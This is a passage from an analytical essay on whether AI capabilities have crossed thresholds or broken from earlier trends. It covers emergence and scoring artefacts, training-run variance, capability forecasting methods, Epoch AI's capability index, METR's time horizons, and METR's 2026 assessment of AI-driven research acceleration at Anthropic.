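A lower Brier score is better. A model that confidently picks one of four letters at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each letter 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. In these experiments the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Falling confidence could also explain some of the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA.

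It is less clear why scores on the four tests start to improve only at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues think these tests are simply harder. The threshold on MMLU may instead be where models learn the answer format, since some models fail multiple-choice tests because they haven't learned to reply with a letter. However, scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start, and the mathematics problems had no options to choose from.

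The 2.2 threshold also applies only to this experiment. Loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens, so a developer who changes either would have to find the threshold again. Once scores began to rise, they rose gradually, so the threshold marks the start of improvement rather than a leap to competence.

Luck can also produce jumps. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training data. Developers usually train only one model of each size because repeating training costs too much. To see how results vary with the seed, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They used 200 seeds at each model size and tested the models on 40-digit numbers.

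At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups. Some models had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers, and others failed almost completely. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see the score jump from the low group to the high one. If the chance of a successful run rises from 40% to 60%, the most common outcome changes from failure to success. On a similar counting task with the same data and settings, scores rose almost in a straight line for some random seeds and jumped for others.

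Zhao and colleagues also found a real scale threshold, but at a much smaller model size than a single run would suggest. One-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the layer was. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers.

For a test closer to ordinary language models, they used two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced some of the final weights with random ones and retrained the models on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times. When the questions made up 10% of the text, runs of the smaller model split into two groups. One scored near zero because the models could not answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. The larger model consistently scored around 25% or above. The two groups remained distinct when the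 researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so strict scoring had not created them.

In another experiment, the models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order, but only the first produces correct English. Most models with three layers got around 70% of new sentences right. Most models with six layers got 100%, but some got 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

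All of these models are tiny by current standards, and resetting the last part of a trained network and then training the whole network further is a lower-compute substitute for training it from scratch 80 times. If the largest models behave the same way, some of the published jumps may be due as much to one lucky training run as to scale.

### Abrupt changes during training

Researchers can also follow a single model as it trains. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 language models this way, focusing on attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. One kind, the induction head, completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B, whatever A and B are. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which adds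 to each token a record of the token before it.

Induction heads form within a short period early in training. During the same period, models become much better at in-context learning, or using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. The change happens in models of every size with more than one layer and appears as a small bump even in the overall loss curve.

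To test whether the heads cause the improvement, the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads could form at a different time, and the timing of the improvement shifted to match. When they disabled the heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar change in a small model trained to label items using examples in its input. The model first learned only to choose at random between the two labels in those examples. Then its loss dropped suddenly to almost zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%, as the induction heads formed.

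An even odder case is "grokking", or delayed generalisation, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022. They trained a small network on half of the entries in a table of division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network got almost all of its training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It did badly on the other half for about 100,000 steps, then improved, and could solve those too after nearly a million steps.

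In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network of this kind, which they had trained themselves, learned modular addition. It represented numbers as rotations and added them with trigonometry. This method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, while the score on new problems hardly moved. The score rose sharply only when the network discarded what it had memorised. In this example, measuring the network's internals would have given plenty of warning of the jump in the test score.

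*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. According to the review, it is still unclear how many of the jumps in behaviour come from a real change in mechanism.

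These changes happen during training, and they don't show that a scale threshold exists. Induction heads form in small models as well as large ones. But the changes do show that a model can learn something suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model's knowledge may consist of many separate pieces that it learns one at a time. If a model learns each of a thousand pieces abruptly but at different times, its average loss still falls smoothly. An ability that requires several pieces would appear only once the model has learned the last of them.

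### Does a jump in accuracy count as emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues argue that the debate about curves misses what scientists normally mean by emergence. Pressure and total mass are enough to predict how water flows through a pipe, without following every molecule. In their view, the behaviour of fluids is emergent because this simpler description works, and emergence of this kind need not be sudden.

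They expect any real case of emergence to show at least some of five signs: a new organisation that comes with size, a sudden change of phase, compressed internal representations, a new set of basic elements for encoding patterns, and the use of what the system learned on one task to solve others. They also require stronger evidence for language models than for crystals or gases. The molecules in a gas are all alike and nobody has adjusted them, so any order in the whole arises without being built in. Training adjusts every weight in a language model using a huge amount of human text, so an impressive ability may have come straight from the data.

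In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) disagrees, and considers these networks' abilities as emergent as anything in physics or biology. People fully understand the simple arithmetic each artificial neuron does, but nobody can use it to work out what the whole network will do. He also notes that changing a single starting weight by a ten-billionth can alter the result as much as replacing all the weights with new random ones. This sensitivity is a good reason to expect individual training runs to differ, as they did for Zhao and colleagues, but a weaker reason to expect thresholds, because the average loss remains predictable despite it.

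*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) turns the complex-systems criticism into three tests: whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the ability, and whether researchers can predict the behaviour from the circuit without looking at individual weights. Induction heads in small models arguably pass the first two. Researchers have not applied any of the tests to most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's fullest list.

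If Krakauer and colleagues are right, most published claims of emergence lack the necessary evidence. But an ability can jump without being emergent in their sense, and that jump will be just as hard for forecasters to predict.

### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a company can predict a larger model's loss well enough to justify the investment without knowing which abilities the model will have. Their examples included GPT-3's sudden success at three-digit addition. People can also type anything into a language model, so its developers may not discover an ability, or a harmful use of it, until long after release.

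OpenAI published a partial answer in its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023. It had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and the prediction was accurate. It had also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The company recorded these predictions before training had finished. They relied on a formula in which the logarithm of the success rate changes smoothly with compute C:

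average of −ln(success rate) = a × C^−k

where a and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. The logarithm largely undoes the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, and that the left side of the formula halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The success rate then goes from 0.1% to 3%, 18% and 42%. The percentages seem to take off after a slow start, but someone who could measure the first two accurately would have predicted the rest.

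The method had limits even in this favourable case. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The report also describes a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by its outcome. GPT-4 did very well on it, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

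Later methods mostly try to measure small models more precisely. Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt each problem until it succeeded, which reveals success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. They predicted the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters almost exactly before they trained it. In 2024, Meta used two steps to predict how its Llama 3 models would score on a set of science questions. It first predicted the loss on the correct answers, then used the relation between loss and accuracy in earlier models to convert that loss into a score. The forecast spanned a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was only slightly too low.

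Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task the models could not yet do. This extra training made the ability appear in models that were smaller or had trained for less time. By varying the amount of extra training, the researchers could estimate when ordinary models would gain the ability without it, in some cases for models with up to four times as much compute. That range is useful for planning the next model, but it is much smaller than the thousandfold range in OpenAI's report.

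Multiple-choice scores remain difficult to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that this is because a score depends on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. The probability of the right answer rises quite predictably with scale, but the probabilities of the wrong answers change less regularly. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and test scores can break down altogether on material unlike the training text.

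The successes of these methods can also make them look more reliable than they are. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) reviewed published data on how test scores change as models grow and found a simple, predictable relation in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores jumped, fell, bounced around or followed no clear pattern, and small changes in the experimental set-up could turn one type of result into another.

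### Reasoning models

Most of this research concerns pretraining, whereas reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. There is a simple reason to expect thresholds there. Training strengthens successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds gives it nothing to work with. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

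1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 0.01% of the time has a 0.6% chance of producing at least one success to learn from in 64 tries. At a 1% success rate, the chance is 47%. An ordinary pretraining gain, too small to show up on most tests, could therefore determine whether reinforcement learning works. But a developer could lower the threshold for it to work by allowing more attempts, using easier practice problems or giving credit for partial success.

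So far, the published training curves are mostly smooth. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one large model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, and the improvement was fairly steady over thousands of training steps. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that success rates during reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time, and it predicted the second half well. But they predicted results on problems similar to the training problems, which is easier than predicting a new ability.

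Abrupt learning does occur when a model starts with almost no successes. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues describe programming puzzles that a model could not solve even with many attempts. During training, the model went a long time with almost no reward, and then its success rate climbed suddenly to nearly 100%. The researchers first had to reward the model for programs that passed some of the checks, because rewarding only complete solutions produced no progress.

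None of these experiments establishes a scale threshold for reasoning models. To establish one, researchers would have to give the same reinforcement learning to many closely spaced sizes of one model, with several seeds for each. This would be enormously expensive at the largest sizes.

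## Has progress over time broken from its earlier trend?

Forecasters can plot ability against release date rather than model size. A trend break would appear as a model far above the line or as a lasting change in the line's slope. Few measures last long enough to show a trend. Models saturate most benchmarks within a few years, and scores on an old test cannot be compared with scores on its replacement, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Researchers have two main workarounds. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and METR rates tasks by how long they take people.

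### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability A, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s:

expected score = 1 / [1 + exp(−s × (A − D))]

A model whose ability (A) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The steepness (s) determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point. A computer searches for the values of A, D and s that best fit the models' scores. No model has to take every test, because if several models took both an easy benchmark and a hard one, we can use their results to estimate how much harder the second is. Chess ratings similarly allow comparisons between players who never met. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ability score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

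| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the record rose by roughly 16 points a year, so the faster rate has lasted for more than two years. If the record had risen by 8 points a year from GPT-4 onwards, it would have been about 154 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was about 20 months ahead of that trend.

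Epoch AI also tested whether progress had changed pace or followed one steady trend. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. On three of these measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate straight lines made the best predictions.

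Reasoning models seem to have driven the change. In Epoch AI's data, the best model without reasoning training in February 2025 was GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6. That was about 12 points above GPT-4, released nearly two years earlier, a gain of about 6 points a year. Models without reasoning training had therefore improved at roughly the old pace. The reasoning model o1 had already scored higher than GPT-4.5 two months before GPT-4.5 was released.

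This is fairly strong evidence of a trend break, in the sense of a lasting change in the growth rate, but it depends on accepting Epoch AI's units. A one-point rise always means the same change in log-odds on a given benchmark. That is a sensible convention, but stretching the scale at one end could change the shape of the trend. Individual scores are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current rate.

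### Was o1-preview a jump?

The years-of-progress formula that AI Impacts used for ships and explosives also works here. o1-preview, the first public reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 5.9 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out 12 weeks later, or 0.23 years. At the rate from before April 2024:

5.9 / 8 − 0.23 = 0.51 years

At the rate from after April 2024:

5.9 / 15 − 0.23 = 0.16 years

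o1-preview, released in September 2024, was six months ahead of the old trend but only two months ahead of the new, faster one. The second gap is small because the new trend already includes the effect of o1-preview and other reasoning models. The old trend is the fairer test of whether the release was unexpected, since nobody could have fitted the new one at the time.

The choice of where the old trend starts affects the result even more than the choice of where it ends. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by only 4.2 points in 15 months, because GPT-4 had been well ahead of its rivals. Measured against the rate of progress in that period alone, o1-preview would be 19 months ahead. All of these figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. The scores are also uncertain, so a step of 5.9 points could really be considerably smaller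 or larger. The change of slope is better supported than any single jump, because it is based on dozens of models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. Its first study combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts. The easiest were 66 single steps of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest were open-ended research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR paid people to attempt many of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took.

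Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^k]

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exponent k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. Those figures imply a very gentle slope, with k at about 0.58. The curve predicts that the model will succeed at 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, yet fail 3% or 4% of tasks that take a person one minute. It predicts 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven seconds. The curve isn't trustworthy that far out, but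 it explains why a model with a five-hour horizon can be exasperating to work with. The 80% horizon was also about the same as for older models, so a person who needed reliability would have noticed little progress.

Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the horizons lie close to a straight line, which means that they double at regular intervals. METR's original estimate was one doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it updated the test with more long tasks, as Time Horizon 1.1, and gave these figures:

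| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend looks faster when it starts later. An acceleration would produce this pattern, but a trend based on fewer models is also more sensitive to a few good ones. Later estimates cluster around four months, including the UK AI Security Institute's 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which suggests that 89 days was somewhat too short. Epoch AI's analysis of the horizons finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Both measures therefore point to a change in 2024, though they disagree about its size, and they are not fully independent because both rely heavily on programming and other checkable tasks.

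### How much to trust the horizons

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

A much larger uncertainty comes from the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, even when only a few people tried. For some tasks nobody succeeded, so METR had to estimate the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised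 the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks take longer than the successful attempts suggest.

The contrast makes sense because if METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts equally and the slope stays the same. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one possible cause of such an error: METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. They would finish faster, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are and the newest models look less capable. The reanalysis is a pseudonymous blog post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so it needs an independent check, but its main conclusion is plausible.

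The lack of long tasks is a harder problem. METR cannot estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time if the model solves most of the tasks in the test. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. METR can therefore no longer use this test to tell whether growth has sped up again in 2026. New long tasks are expensive because somebody has to pay several experts to work for days on each one.

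METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Why benchmarks seem to fall suddenly

Progress looks most dramatic on individual benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that require the test-taker to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from specialists in many academic fields.

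| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (2023) | About 30 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 35% (July 2023) | 87% (July 2025) | 24 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 48% (February 2026) | 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 10% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

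The GPQA Diamond figures come from Epoch AI and the MMLU figures from Understanding AI. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think achieved the later scores on ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-6 Astra the later score on FrontierMath Tier 4. The Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set between the two dates. Even so, within 14 months, a benchmark that nearly every model had failed became almost useless for comparing the best models.

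A constant rate of improvement can produce such a collapse, because of the S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's formula. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 ECI points and a steepness of 0.2, and suppose that the best model improves by exactly 15 points a year:

| Month | Ability of the best model | Score | Gain in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 5% | |
| 4 | 130 | 12% | 7 points |
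| 8 | 135 | 27% | 15 points |
| 12 | 140 | 50% | 23 points |
| 16 | 145 | 73% | 23 points |
| 20 | 150 | 88% | 15 points |
| 24 | 155 | 95% | 7 points |

The second column rises by the same amount at each step, but the score rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. A straight line through the scores at months 0 and 4 would predict 26% at month 12, when the score is 50%. A journalist writing at month 16 would report that AI had gone from answering about a quarter of the questions correctly to nearly three quarters in eight months.

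Scores rise even faster if the problems are all about equally hard. Near the top of the range, errors in the questions can hold scores down. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so according to Understanding AI a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. MMLU scores rose only from 86.4% in 2023 to 90.2% in 2025. Anyone who followed this benchmark alone could have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, while the ECI was rising faster than before.

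The shorter lifetimes of recent benchmarks are poor evidence for the acceleration of 2024, because steeper benchmarks, more computing power spent on each question, or developers training for a famous test would also shorten them. The ECI is a better guide because it allows for differences in difficulty and steepness, but it cannot fully correct for companies that train their models to do well on the kinds of task in its benchmarks.

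### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important evidence of a second acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR carried out the assessment between 12 August and 29 October.

METR saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, data on training methods and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of how much code people and AI produced. It also interviewed about 15 employees, and two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration helped throughout, according to the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor got to. Anthropic could withhold material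 it considered too sensitive, and did so in a few cases.

The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR's report, as cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

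The unreleased models matter a good deal. METR dated each one by when most employees could start using it, to put it on the same timeline as the public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training for the newest ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that people who look only at public releases can still argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

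The interval understates the true uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

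The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly constant rate since 2024, while Anthropic's models apparently sped up sharply. Unreleased models that the public index misses could explain some of the difference. But a company that starts behind its rivals can also improve faster than they do while it catches up. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

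Progress could also have jumped once and then accelerated more modestly. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. METR's current trend is about 29 AECI points a year. The data also fit a one-time jump with Mythos, a larger class of model than Anthropic had built before, and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay accepts that a jump alone does not fit. There are too few models after October 2025 to separate the size of the jump from the change in slope very precisely.

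After weighing all the evidence, including what they could not publish, most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate, and some of the team disagreed with the majority.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If progress doubled and the causes multiply one another, AI's contribution is:

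2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

This agrees with the 1.7 that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. However, the 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the share. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas.

Staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate very little weight. People voted quickly, with emoji, and an employee who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated productivity from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if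 the new code is as good and as concise as the old, AI coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and more research output does not improve models proportionally when experiments also need chips.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information from the published version and cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the cuts and say which conclusions depended on the hidden material, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement defending the cuts by Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy. He argued that the details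 were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That may be true, but the cuts leave outsiders with one benchmark-based estimate and a summary of expert opinion.

METR does not take payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to go public, so it might have welcomed news that its research is speeding up. But its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down, so the news might also have been unwelcome.

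### What people close to the companies had expected

METR had expected to find much less acceleration. It explains that a large one would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have had to increase greatly to compensate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has studied AI-driven acceleration closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

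In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written several months earlier, after Mythos, Benjamin Todd listed four possible explanations for a burst of progress. One was that AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive, but he did not think this was happening. He found it more plausible that Anthropic had brought future progress forward by training a model about five times larger, which it could not keep doing at the same rate. METR's later conclusion about compute counts against this as an explanation of the whole year, but does not rule out a one-time jump in spring.

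Anthropic's staff were less surprised. In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document stated this with less certainty. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his.

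The two organisations had already disagreed about this evidence. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and crudely worded staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was over a number close to two, and the uncertainty on both sides was much larger than the distance to the threshold.

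### Has AI's help become self-sustaining?

An AI that speeds up research by 1.7 times has not necessarily crossed the feedback threshold. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on two rates: how much each new model adds to the speed of research, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. If research speeds up by a factor g with each generation of models and the work needed for the next generation grows by a factor d, then:

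time for the next generation = time for the last one × d / g

The waits shrink only while g is larger than d. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months of unaided work, AI already makes the work 1.7 times as fast, and each later generation takes 30% more work than the one before:

| Extra speed from each generation | First wait | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1 months | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
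| 20% | 7.1 months | 7.6 | 8.3 | 9.0 |

The first column is the same in both rows, so a company cannot tell which row it is in from a single measurement of the current speed-up, which is roughly what METR provides. To find out, the company needs to measure the speed-up over several successive generations and subtract the effect of new staff and chips.

Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR's figure of roughly two doesn't test that estimate, because it describes the current speed of research, not how much each improvement adds to the next.

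Parts of the work that AI cannot speed up also limit the effect. If AI speeds up a share f of the work 12 times and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

1 / [(1 − f) + f / 12]

If f is 46%, the speed-up is 1.7, so the Slack polls and METR's much lower estimate could in principle both be right. But with the same f, even an infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of only about 1.9. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over more of the process, for example by choosing experiments or getting by with fewer of them.

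There are some signs that progress has broken from its earlier trend. AI's share of the acceleration seems to have grown between late 2025 and October 2026, and staff report twice the productivity gain they reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, though METR distrusts those polls. METR also found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It says it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. People still run the research, and AI mostly assists them. McCandlish interprets the report to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

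A self-sustaining loop should eventually make growth on the public measures keep getting faster. Epoch AI fitted such a curve, a hyperbola, but a pair of straight lines predicted the data better. Those lines mostly describe the period before AI did much of the research, so they are weak evidence about 2027. If the loop has begun, the models that Anthropic and its competitors train next year should score above even the trend that METR measured, and the gap should widen with each new model.

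## Do tests of general intelligence show that a line has been crossed?

Judging whether AI has crossed the general-intelligence threshold requires a stated criterion, not just evidence of fast progress. People have been announcing AGI since 2023, often without stating a criterion.

### "Sparks" and the first claim of arrival

In March 2023 researchers at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of an early version of GPT-4. They wrote many of the tasks themselves, because the model might have seen the questions in standard benchmarks. One task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they wouldn't fall over. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and laying the laptop on top. It could also solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, according to *The Rise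 and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The researchers thought it reasonable to see GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" listed what GPT-4 lacked, including long-term memory, a way to go on learning, and the ability to plan an answer before starting to write it. The paper's striking examples don't show how often the model fails. Outsiders also could not test the version that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had studied.

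*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that this debate has largely ignored psychology, which already has a definition of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on very different ones too, and psychologists call the common factor g. Someone who is excellent at algebra, for example, probably has a better than average vocabulary. Such inferences are unsafe for language models. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam but could not remember a user from one conversation to the next.

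Later in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in an essay that AGI had already arrived. Their evidence, as Musser explains, was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers train language models on one narrow task, as they do chess engines, but Agüera y Arcas thinks predicting text is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do a much broader range of tasks.

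Human reasoning doesn't depend entirely on language, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly. He is right about the range of tasks models can attempt, which anyone can check by typing in a request. But a model that attempted everything and did most of it badly would also qualify as general. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, complains that even GPT-6 Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it has no creative spark. That is a much higher standard, which many people would fail.

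### The argument from human imperfection

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models are already AGI. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do, and they want to judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three tiers of evidence:

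- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test that other San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which was more often than they recognised the real people.
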